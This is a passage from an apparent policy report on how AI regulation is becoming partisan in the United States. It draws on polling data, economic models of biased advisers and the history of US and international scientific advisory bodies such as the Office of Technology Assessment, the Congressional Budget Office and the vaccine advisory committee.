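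The two questions about speed may show voters taking cues from leaders. The partisan gap was 5 points in late spring and about 25 in late September. Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected one. But the polls came from different pollsters and used different wording, which may account for some of the change. AP-NORC also finished interviewing the day before Trump signed the accord with the AI companies, so its poll could not measure any effect the accord had on Republicans.

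*Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), by the consultancy Penta Group, lists a 12-point party gap on safety review, citing the AI Policy Institute via NBC News. The figure seems to come from a question that made voters choose between a review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach. When the institute asked only whether people supported a formal review, Republican support was 2 points higher than Democratic support. Republican support was nearly the same on both questions, so almost all of the gap came from higher Democratic support when the alternative was light regulation.

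Earlier evidence also suggests that Republicans and Democrats agree on testing. The Program for Public Consultation gave people arguments for and against each proposal before asking their opinion (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, yet 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats still wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test first.

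National security reverses the usual partisan gap. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls and national-security tests of powerful models. But fear of falling behind China can weaken Republican support for caution. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over slowing down if the country might fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead.

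Views of AI companies have divided more clearly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of well-known companies' reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans, by growing margins. The newspaper also claimed that Democrats have almost no favorable view of AI companies, but these figures don't show that. Anthropic, in the ranking for the first time, had a gap of only 1 point, even though the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Perhaps most voters had not heard about the dispute or didn't care about it.

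### An issue that neither party owns

Political scientists say a party owns an issue when the public associates the issue with that party and trusts it more to handle it. Democrats have long owned health care. Neither party owned AI in 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in the summer that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April to choose between the parties, 51 percent named the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

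AI was also less important to voters than campaign coverage implied. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May, 1 percent of likely voters in competitive districts said AI should be Congress's top priority. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Cygnal found after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, also at 1 percent. Yet more than half of voters in the exit poll used in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) called data centers a major factor.

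These results are compatible because a voter who cares most about grocery prices can also care about a nearby data center, but will answer "prices" if a poll question allows only one answer. Cygnal's respondents also included AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, along with health insurers and drug companies. Many voters have an opinion about AI, but few base their vote on it, which leaves party leaders considerable freedom to decide their party's position.

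Campaign groups had not used much of that freedom by election day. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks of two rival groups, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races. Their advertisements largely avoided AI, so viewers would have learned little from them about which party favored regulation. Other groups did campaign on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' record on AI in four states, while Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation, ran advertisements against candidates of both parties.

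### Factions inside the parties

Some of the deepest disagreements over AI are within the parties. In Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), only 13 percent of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, although Trump was trying to deregulate the industry. Republican senators had already split over regulation in 2025, when Ted Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI and Marsha Blackburn turned against the plan. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

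Penta Group lists other alliances from 2026. Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican, signed a letter demanding that data centers disclose their energy use, and a House committee approved an AI security bill 29 to 0. Penta warns that such coalitions may break up when debate moves from disclosure to enforcement. In Illinois, agreement began to break down even earlier, over a duty to report data.

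The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) describes a split among people who work on AI policy between "accelerationists", who want faster development, and "safetyists", who want more caution. It criticizes each camp for coming to define itself by opposing the other. Neither camp matches a party yet. If one joined the Democrats and the other the Republicans, this quarrel among specialists would easily become a partisan one.

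Ordinary citizens' views on AI regulation don't seem to start from ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 Americans, and had them choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. Respondents' preferences varied with how risky they thought AI was, but not with their position on the left or right. None of the proposals named a party, though, and Cohen's students would also have looked independent of their party if nobody had told them its position.

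### Whether politicization could have been avoided

Members of the AI safety community disagree about whether they could have kept their subject out of party politics. Some think tactics matter a great deal, and advise experts to keep some distance from existing culture-war disputes, brief both parties, publish joint statements by people with different politics, and produce test results that everyone can check. Some of them also think the community alienated Trump's supporters by working too closely with Democrats during the Biden years. Jacobson and colleagues give some support to the view that tactics matter, since they attribute early bipartisan backing to the choices of the people who promoted the bills.

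Gun control is a common example of an issue that became partisan. It was largely a question of crime prevention until 1977, when members of the National Rifle Association replaced leaders interested in hunting and marksmanship with leaders devoted to gun rights. The activists who made that choice could have chosen differently, but they had a large membership behind them, which the perhaps one thousand AI safety specialists lack.

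Others think an issue becomes partisan mainly because voters start to care about it. In a two-party system with primary elections, a politician who finds such an issue has a strong incentive to claim it and blame the other side. Once AI matters enough to voters, they argue, it will divide the parties whatever the experts did in 2023. This view favors keeping attention low for as long as possible and passing bills while few people are watching. Some journalists call this quiet, productive side of American lawmaking the "Secret Congress". Lee's findings on presidents fit this argument, because experts cannot stop a president from taking a side.

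Public opinion on data centers is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that voters take their positions from party leaders. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centers rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. Among Republicans it rose from 39 percent to 54 percent, while a Republican president was promoting the construction of AI infrastructure. The gap between the parties went from 18 points to 15, a change too small to mean much. By November voters were rejecting data centers in local ballot measures, and most Republicans in the exit poll opposed having one nearby, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

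Republican voters apparently didn't need cues from party leaders to form opinions on an issue that might affect their own electricity bills. Partisan cues probably have more influence on opinions about AI systems escaping their operators' control, because almost nobody has seen this happen and most people have to rely on someone else's account. In June 2026, supporters of both parties still gave similar answers about off switches and safety tests, but few politicians had yet told them that one of those answers was the other party's position.

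## How politicians choose which experts to believe

Legislators who can't judge a technical claim about AI can usually find out who is making it, which way that person leans and who else trusts them. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of how a sensible listener would use this information. In some of these models, the listener has reason to favor advisers whom most people would call biased.

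### Why a biased adviser can be useful

The political scientist Randall Calvert published an influential model of this kind in 1985. A decision-maker has to choose a policy without knowing how it will turn out, and can consult advisers who know more but make mistakes. Some advisers lean toward the policy and others lean against it. Each gives only a simple recommendation, since a busy politician can't absorb the whole analysis. Calvert showed that, under reasonable conditions, a rational decision-maker should choose advisers who share the decision-maker's own leaning, even if their advice is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear.

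A biased adviser will occasionally make a recommendation that goes against their bias. Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that such an unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. For example, if a friend who likes almost every restaurant in town warns against one, it is probably very bad.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) restates Calvert's idea as a game. A policymaker favors a project whose costs are uncertain, and an adviser who knows the costs says yes or no. The best adviser is one who likes the project exactly as much as the policymaker does, because that person says yes whenever the policymaker would go ahead knowing the costs, and no otherwise. An adviser who strongly dislikes the project says no so often that the policymaker goes ahead anyway.

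Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. In an illustrative case, a legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a type of AI system poses a severe risk, and will vote for a safety mandate only if that chance rises above 50 percent. In 1,000 such cases, the risk would be severe in 300 and mild in 700.

A neutral adviser who is right 80 percent of the time would warn in 240 of the 300 severe cases and, by mistake, in 140 of the 700 mild ones. Since 240 of those 380 warnings would be correct, a warning raises the legislator's belief that the case is severe to 63 percent and changes the vote. A known skeptic warns in half of the severe cases and 2 percent of the mild ones, so 150 of 164 warnings are correct, and a warning raises the belief to 91 percent. A habitual warner warns in 98 percent of severe cases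 and 60 percent of mild ones, so 294 of 714 warnings are correct. A warning then raises the belief to only 41 percent, and the legislator still votes no.

| Adviser | Belief after a warning | Belief after reassurance | Right votes in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63% | 10% | 80 |
| Known skeptic | 91% | 18% | 84 |
| Habitual warner | 41% | 2% | 70 |

A vote is right if it supports a mandate when the risk is severe or opposes one when the risk is mild. Without advice, the legislator would always vote no and be right in 70 cases out of 100. The habitual warner's advice doesn't improve on that, even though this adviser almost never misses a severe risk. The skeptic misses half of the severe risks but is still the most useful of the three advisers to this legislator.

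How much a warning changes a legislator's belief depends on what the legislator thinks of the adviser, and the legislator may be wrong. A careful researcher who is right 80 percent of the time will raise the belief only to 41 percent if the legislator thinks the researcher warns habitually. Experts seen by one party as allies of the other face this problem. A Republican senator may assume that someone who advised the Biden White House would have warned about AI anyway, and so learn little from the warning, however good the tests behind it were. The same warning from Trump's adviser David Sacks would probably be much more persuasive.

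Those experts can still influence their own side, but mostly by reassuring it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a system is dangerous. If an expert who usually warns of danger says the system is safe, the legislator's estimate will drop to 10 percent, and the legislator will vote against the mandate. The same reassurance from an expert who is usually skeptical of the danger would lower the estimate only to 54 percent, and the legislator would still vote in favor. An AI safety researcher close to the Democrats might therefore change the most Democratic votes by telling legislators that some popular fear is exaggerated.

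The 50 percent threshold makes sense only if a missed danger is as bad as an unnecessary mandate, which few people would accept for a catastrophe. If the legislator thought a missed danger nine times as bad, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. The legislator would then support the mandate before hearing from anyone, and would still support it after the skeptic's reassurance left the belief at 18 percent. An expert might therefore do better to talk about the consequences of being wrong than to argue for a higher estimate of the risk.

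### Why advice gets vaguer as interests diverge

Another model explains why some conversations between experts and politicians contain so little information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who doesn't but has to act. The two want somewhat different things, and the sender can say anything without a direct penalty. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing behavior alone, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Advice can be more informative when their preferences are more similar.

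A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through an example in which the sender is a president's adviser, and the same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a risk can have any severity from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and a legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the risk is severe. The adviser always wants the rule to be 10 points stricter, and the legislator knows this. If the legislator took exact figures at face value, an adviser who found a severity of 40 would report 50. The legislator could subtract 10, but then the adviser would report 60, and the legislator would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

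The adviser can still credibly give a cruder report, saying only whether the severity is above or below 30. If the adviser says "low", the legislator sets the rule at 15, the middle of that range, and if the adviser says "high", at 65. An adviser who found a severity of 20 would want a rule of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so exaggerating would backfire. If their preferred rules differed by only 5 points, the adviser could credibly use three categories, but if they differed by 25 points or more, the legislator would ignore the adviser.

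The "high" category is much wider than the other. A listener who knows that the adviser always wants stricter rules can't distinguish a severity of 35 from one of 95, because the adviser calls both "high". This is awkward for the AI safety community, whose central claim is that some risks are far worse than others.

The model describes a single exchange in which the listener cannot check the adviser's claims, such as a forecast of human extinction. An adviser who expects to return next year has more reason to be accurate, although some advisers slant their reports to protect their reputations.

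Che and Kartik (2007) conclude in *Opinions as Incentives* that a decision-maker's best adviser disagrees with them at least a little. They consider advisers who want the same outcome as the decision-maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees has more reason to look for evidence but reveals less of what they find. For example, a researcher who thinks a senator underestimates a risk is more likely to run an extra test, but also more likely to leave out a reassuring result.

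The adviser who knows most about an issue may not share a politician's views. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser who knows less, a better-informed adviser who is more biased, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. Legislators often face this choice on AI, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

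### Which research each party cites

Evidence from Congress fits these models fairly well. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, compared the science that the two sides cited in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and in 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. They matched the scientific references to a database of 122 million publications.

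Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited research an average of 196 more times in the next two-year Congress. This is stronger evidence than the overall gap because it compares the same committee before and after the change. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning think tanks.

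The two sides also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited research appeared in both sides' documents, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if party made no difference. A paper cited once can't appear on both sides, so Furnas and colleagues also looked at papers cited at least twice. Both parties' committees had cited 31 percent of these, compared with an expected 59 percent. Different priorities explain some of the gap, but it persisted when the documents dealt with the same subject. For example, two think tanks on opposite sides published papers on the minimum wage that cited 62 studies between them, only one of which appeared in both. The left-leaning think tank cited several studies of who gains from a higher wage, while the right-leaning one cited almost only studies of job losses.

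Much of the research in the committee documents came through witnesses, since hearing transcripts and prepared statements make up most of the meeting records. In a preliminary analysis of witness data collected by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans relied more on witnesses from outside universities and research. Congress has been holding fewer hearings with fewer witnesses, so experts now have fewer chances to testify.

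Distrust may explain part of the difference. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. They found that 96 percent of the Democrats and 64 percent of the Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and only 10 percent of the Republicans trusted them completely. Scientists in the United States are mostly Democrats, so a Republican staff member who discounts them somewhat may be reasoning like the legislator in the example. Scientists may also study the questions that interest Democrats, which would give Democrats more to cite.

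The rare papers that both parties cite suggest what might help research reach both sides. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that these papers were older, more prominent in their fields and less likely to be preprints (papers posted before peer review). In computer science, the overlap between the papers each party cited was only 20 to 25 percent of what would be expected by chance, compared with about half in economics. Much AI safety research is recent computer science that first appears as a preprint, so it starts with several disadvantages. But the study's congressional documents go only as far as the Congress that ended in January 2021, before AI became a prominent political issue, and its results are correlations.

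Furnas told Northwestern University that the parties want different things from tax policy but cite some of the same economists. A party can therefore accept an expert's measurements while rejecting the expert's preferred policy, which is encouraging for people who test AI models.

Partisan think tanks make it easier for each party to avoid the other's experts. Think tanks research policy and promote their proposals, and the partisan ones give politicians on their side free research and draft policies, which political scientists call a legislative subsidy. Furnas and colleagues describe the staff of partisan think tanks as moving frequently between government, party and campaign jobs. E. J. Fagan's *The Thinkers* (2024) links the rise of these organizations to the polarization of American politics. In the models' terms, a think tank offers a legislator an adviser who is known to share the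 legislator's leaning. It can also answer questions the same afternoon. Independent researchers have to compete with these advantages, usually without knowing the legislator's staff.

### Deciding, justifying and gaining standing

A citation doesn't show whether a politician read the paper before making up their mind. Boswell's *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008) distinguishes three uses of expertise. Instrumental use helps an organization decide what to do. Substantiating use supports a position it already holds. Legitimizing use makes it look competent and entitled to its role because it consults experts.

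Boswell expects organizations judged by their results to use expertise to improve their policies. Organizations judged by their words and decisions have more reason to use it to gain standing. Using expertise to support a position should be common where a policy is contested and the opposing sides accept that evidence can settle the matter. If they think the dispute is about values or interests, popular support decides it, and experts are less useful even for supporting a position. Partisan conflict over AI could therefore increase the demand for experts at first and reduce it later, if the parties come to argue mainly about whose interests AI should serve.

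Boswell studied the European Commission's department for immigration and asylum because it seemed especially likely to use expertise symbolically. Her case study therefore shows that symbolic use can happen, but not how often it does. Her criteria for telling the uses of expertise apart are more widely helpful. Officials who want to use research to decide something take a close interest in its findings and don't much care whether the public knows about it. Officials looking for support pick topics and results that suit their position and publicize them selectively. Officials looking for standing publicize that they consult experts, and may have little to do with the research.

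Politicians can use experts to improve their public standing and to get information at the same time. Boswell noted in *The return of the expert* (2020) that British leaders appeared beside scientific and medical advisers at daily press conferences early in the Covid-19 pandemic, only a few years after campaigners had disparaged experts in the Brexit debate. The publicity helped the government's standing, but ministers also needed to know how fast the virus was spreading.

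Politicians can have honest reasons to choose an expert who helps them justify a decision. Letterie and Swank extend their model to a policymaker who needs parliament's approval. The policymaker should choose a like-minded adviser to learn the truth, but an adviser whose views are closer to those of the member with the deciding vote to persuade parliament. A like-minded adviser can serve both purposes if that member is only mildly opposed. Otherwise, the policymaker may have to accept less useful advice to get a more persuasive adviser. Senate Democrats who want an AI safety law in 2027 will probably need a few Republican votes, so they might do better with a witness those Republicans already trust than with the researcher whose advice the Democrats value most.

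### Access without influence

An expert can lose influence and still be invited to testify, because politicians may choose witnesses for their predictability, which also makes their advice uninformative. Committee staff like to know what a witness will say, so a researcher who reliably supports the chair's bill is a safe choice, but the other members can predict the testimony just as easily. The six academics who all supported Colorado's facial recognition bill may have changed some votes, or may only have given its supporters something to quote.

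Private meetings can become less informative in the same way. If an official comes to think an expert always wants stricter rules, the expert may be able to convey only whether the risk is high or low, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The official may keep meeting the expert out of courtesy, or because it would be embarrassing to stop consulting a well-known scientist. A party leader who needs to look serious about AI benefits from the expert's presence, whatever the expert says.

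Experts may be the last to notice when officials aren't using their advice to make decisions, because they get meetings and polite letters either way. Boswell's distinctions suggest that officials who ask how a test worked, and ask before they have drafted the bill, are probably trying to decide something. An invitation that comes after the announcement, with a photographer present, is more likely meant to back a decision already made or to improve the officials' standing. The best evidence is how officials respond to unwelcome advice, so an expert who has only told a party what it hoped to hear can't know whether anyone was listening.

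## How advisory bodies lose access, and why some keep it

Officials who dislike the advice they get can close an advisory body, dismiss its members, stop calling meetings, or move its work into an office run by political appointees. American officials have used all of these methods, sometimes against bodies with a reputation for fairness. Yet a few bodies have given powerful politicians equally unwelcome news for decades and still have their staff and budget.

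### Closing the body

The President's Science Advisory Committee advised every president from Eisenhower to Nixon. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists in American politics, its members supervised panels of several hundred scientists in total. Together with the president's science adviser, they gave the White House independent opinions on proposals from government departments, which tend to favor their own projects.

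Nixon wanted to build a supersonic airliner and Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, led a confidential review of the airliner for the White House and then testified against it in Congress in 1970. Other current and former members opposed missile defense in public. They said they were speaking as private citizens, but Nixon seems not to have accepted the distinction. In early 1973 he abolished the committee and its staff office, and passed some of the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation.

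Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002) calls this public opposition an immediate reason for the decision. It was probably not the only one, since Nixon was also reducing the White House staff. By going public, the advisers gained influence that they might not have had in private. Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, and Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971. But the advisers' access depended on the president alone, and he could end it without anyone's approval. Congress put a science office back in the White House in 1976, this time by law.

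Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, partly to avoid depending on the president's experts. Its founders designed it to be neutral. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) describes a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, drawn evenly from the House and the Senate. Only the board and senior committee members could request a study. The office could not recommend a policy, so its reports set out several options and the likely results of each.

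The early leaders of the Office of Technology Assessment still got into trouble. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts that one director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of priorities for study, hoping to inform policy. Congress disliked this, and Peterson lasted less than a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, kept the office out of controversy and waited for requests. By 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one closer to the Democrats, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible.

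Four years later, a new Republican majority stopped its funding. The office cost $22 million a year and had fewer than 200 employees, so closing it saved very little. Bimber (1998) argues in *The Death of an Agency* that Congress chose to close it because it was small, little known and without a constituency. The new majority wanted to show that it could close an agency, and larger agencies had powerful groups to defend them.

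The office's critics gave other reasons. A full study usually took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that reports often arrived after Congress had written the legislation. Others said it duplicated the work of other agencies. Its neutrality was also less secure than its rules suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality control in a 1984 paper but accused it of trying to discredit President Reagan's missile defense program. Senator Jesse Helms repeated the charge in 1988. Three outside reviewers had commended the disputed study, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense too.

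Bimber and the critics are probably both partly right. If Republicans had seen the office mainly as a liberal agency, they would have had a reason to close it whatever its size. But some Republicans defended it, including Amo Houghton, who wanted to move a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee objected that this would harm the research service, and the plan failed.

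The office's founding law is still in force, but Congress has not funded the office since. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Other agencies have taken over only part of its work. Political Science Now's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* summarizes research finding that committees that relied on the office have not since attracted the same level of witnesses from research organizations.

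### Replacing the members

Replacing advisers is often more useful to officials than closing their committee, because the new members can support the officials' policies under the committee's name. President George W. Bush's administration did this in 2001 with the State Department's expert panel on arms control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* reports that the administration dismissed the whole panel, including its chair, Richard Garwin, who had argued with Nixon about the airliner three decades earlier.

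At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), replacing advisers has become almost routine. In October 2017 its administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from its advisory boards, saying the money compromised their independence. The policy removed many academics, but no similar rule barred scientists who worked for companies the agency regulates. A year later, Pruitt's successor dismissed a panel of specialists on particulate matter, the fine soot and dust that damages lungs and hearts. A federal court struck down the grant policy in 2020, but by then the boards had many new members.

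President Biden's administrator then dismissed everyone on the two main boards in 2021, arguing that the previous administration had compromised them. Trump's officials dismissed both boards again in January 2025. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes these changes, reports that the agency filled its clean air committee in March 2026 and its Science Advisory Board a month later. The new clean air committee has the same chair as in Trump's first term, and its members include a steel industry official. The Science Advisory Board is 11 members smaller, and several of its members come from the chemical industry. After one administration replaced a whole board, the next had a reason to do the same, even if only to undo the damage.

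The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee had conflicts of interest and had acted as a "rubber stamp" for drug companies. His appointees voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on Covid-19 shots. In January 2026 the government cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

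The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy, a Biden appointee, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointments, the new committee's votes and the January changes. Murphy relied partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires such panels to be balanced, and called the appointees "distinctly unqualified" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). He also found that the government had bypassed the committee when it changed the childhood schedule, although Congress had required the committee's involvement (Healthcare Journal of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Changes to U.S. Vaccine Advisory System*).

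The administration appealed only the part of the order about the appointments. Government lawyers complained in Woodward and Zorn's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". When the appeals court heard the case on October 6, its chief judge said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

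The medical groups have won a good deal in court but have not gotten the old committee back. Murphy's order stopped the new members from advising, but it did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed. By the October hearing, the committee had canceled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. Meanwhile, the health department revised the committee's charter to broaden its scope and focus more on vaccine risks.

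Members of a board that Congress created can also lose their seats. Congress founded the National Science Board in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation, and gave its members staggered six-year terms so that no president would replace them all at once. On April 24, 2026, all 22 members received emails saying that President Trump had dismissed them, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The White House later cited constitutional doubts about board members whom the Senate had not confirmed.

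### Moving the work and canceling the meetings

For most of its history, the EPA kept its research office separate from the offices that write its rules. Graham (2026), in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reports that in 2025 the agency replaced this office with a new unit inside the administrator's office. Scientists in such a unit might keep their laboratories and projects, but a political appointee is now much closer to decisions about which questions they study and when they publish.

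Outsiders find relocation harder to contest than dismissal. A fired committee member can talk to a reporter the same day, but a government scientist who drops a line of research to please a new supervisor may never mention it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't help, because it doesn't cover groups made up entirely of government employees.

Officials can also leave a committee in place but keep it from meeting. The US Preventive Services Task Force reviews evidence on screening tests and preventive drugs, and insurers must cover those it recommends most strongly. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the task force did not meet between March 2025 and the summer of 2026 because the administration blocked four attempts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that the health secretary may remove the task force's members and override its decisions. The government also closed a committee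 of patients and doctors on long Covid before its first meeting, according to NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026).

### The scale of the dismissals since 2025

The federal government normally has about 1,000 advisory committees, and every administration closes some. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* calculates that since 1997 the government had closed an average of 39 a year and created 47. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it created six and closed about 160. Biden's administration closed only six of those 160 before it left office. Agencies had advised against almost a third of the year's closures.

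Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, which reproduces an analysis by the journal Nature, counts more than 100 closures at science agencies alone. The health department closed 77 committees in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in the previous fiscal year. NASA closed six of its 11. The Energy Department merged six specialist panels into one, whose chair says it is taking researchers' concerns seriously. NPR cites a higher count from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which found that science agencies closed 150 committees in 2025 alone. The totals differ because the counts cover different agencies and periods, but they all suggest an unusually high number of closures.

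A White House spokesman said that advisory committees had done little to inform policy during the pandemic, and some researchers accept part of the argument for closing them. Carrie Wolinetz, a former official at the National Institutes of Health, told Nature that committees can outlive their purpose and that officials should review them regularly. But the surviving committees also met in public less often. The health department held 91 public meetings in 2025, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. If the administration had only wanted to remove duplication, the remaining committees would presumably have had at least as much to do.

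In some cases, officials clearly wanted different experts rather than fewer. Bloomberg Law reports that the new Homeland Security Advisory Council included Trump's former lawyer Rudy Giuliani and the founder of Bikers for Trump. The energy secretary chose five researchers known for disputing the scientific consensus on climate change to write a report in private. Two advocacy groups accused the Energy Department of evading the law on advisory committees, and a court ruled against the department in January 2026.

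### The office that both parties need

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, two years after the Office of Technology Assessment, and the two were about the same size in 1995. The Congressional Budget Office also serves both parties and makes no policy recommendations. Its estimates have angered both parties. In 1994 it estimated that President Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its first years, which helped the plan's opponents. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican plan to replace President Obama's health law would leave 24 million more people without insurance after a decade.

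Yet the Congress that closed the technology office insisted on keeping the budget office central to its work. Republicans wanted Clinton to agree to balance the budget in seven years, but they worried that his staff would use optimistic forecasts. They needed an estimate he could not easily dismiss. In November 1995, to end a government shutdown, the two sides agreed on a goal of balancing the budget by 2002 according to the Congressional Budget Office's estimates.

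The law also makes the office part of ordinary legislative work by requiring it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Congress limits spending and deficits, and members can use these estimates to object to bills that break the limits. The Senate can also pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes that most bills need, through a procedure called reconciliation. A party using it must show that its bill meets the budget targets Congress has set. Both parties therefore need the office's figures, the majority to pass its bills and the minority to attack them.

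No such procedure depended on the technology office. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* compares it with the agencies that survived and concludes, as quoted in Cato Unbound, that its contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". A senator could vote on a satellite program without a technology assessment, however useful one might have been. The budget office was no bigger, which suggests that small size alone did not doom the technology office. Its lack of regular users was probably more dangerous.

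The budget office has survived several attempts to weaken it. In 2017 some House Republicans proposed abolishing the division that estimates what bills will cost, but about half of the House's Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the proposal. Congress could legally have abolished the division, and either chamber can dismiss the office's director with a simple resolution. Members have mostly chosen not to use that power, presumably because they expect to be in the minority again and to want figures their opponents did not write.

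The office's survival has not guaranteed its influence. In 2025 it estimated that Trump's tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans had passed the law by measuring its cost against a different starting point, chosen by the chairman of the Budget Committee, which counted the extension of expiring tax cuts as free. The office published its figures and newspapers printed them, but the majority still got around the rule that the figures were supposed to enforce.

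### Two climate bodies

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. A smaller group of scientists had previously advised international organizations on greenhouse gases, but it represented no government, and the United States and others preferred a panel that governments would control. Scientists write the panel's long reports. Officials from its member countries (195 in 2025) then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, and the scientists attend to make sure that no sentence contradicts the full report.

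This procedure makes it embarrassing for a government to reject the findings later, since its own officials accepted the wording. It also limits what the scientists can say. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, and most of a passage on international cooperation. The material remained in the full report, which few ministers read. But governments do not always feel bound by what they approve. Two months after approving a report on limiting warming to 1.5 degrees in 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" it.

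In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the panel. That deprived it of an important member, but Trump could not close it or dismiss its scientists, as he could with an American committee. Other governments still wanted an assessment that both rich and poor countries had accepted, because their negotiations are much harder without one. The panel is therefore protected partly by its procedure and partly because no single government controls it.

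The Climate Change Act of 2008, which only a handful of members of Parliament opposed, requires the British government to set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years in advance. Before setting a limit, ministers must get advice from the Climate Change Committee, and if they choose a different level, they must explain why to Parliament. The committee also reports on progress every year, and the government must reply. Ministers in the United Kingdom's four governments jointly appoint the committee's members, which makes it difficult for one prime minister to fill it with allies.

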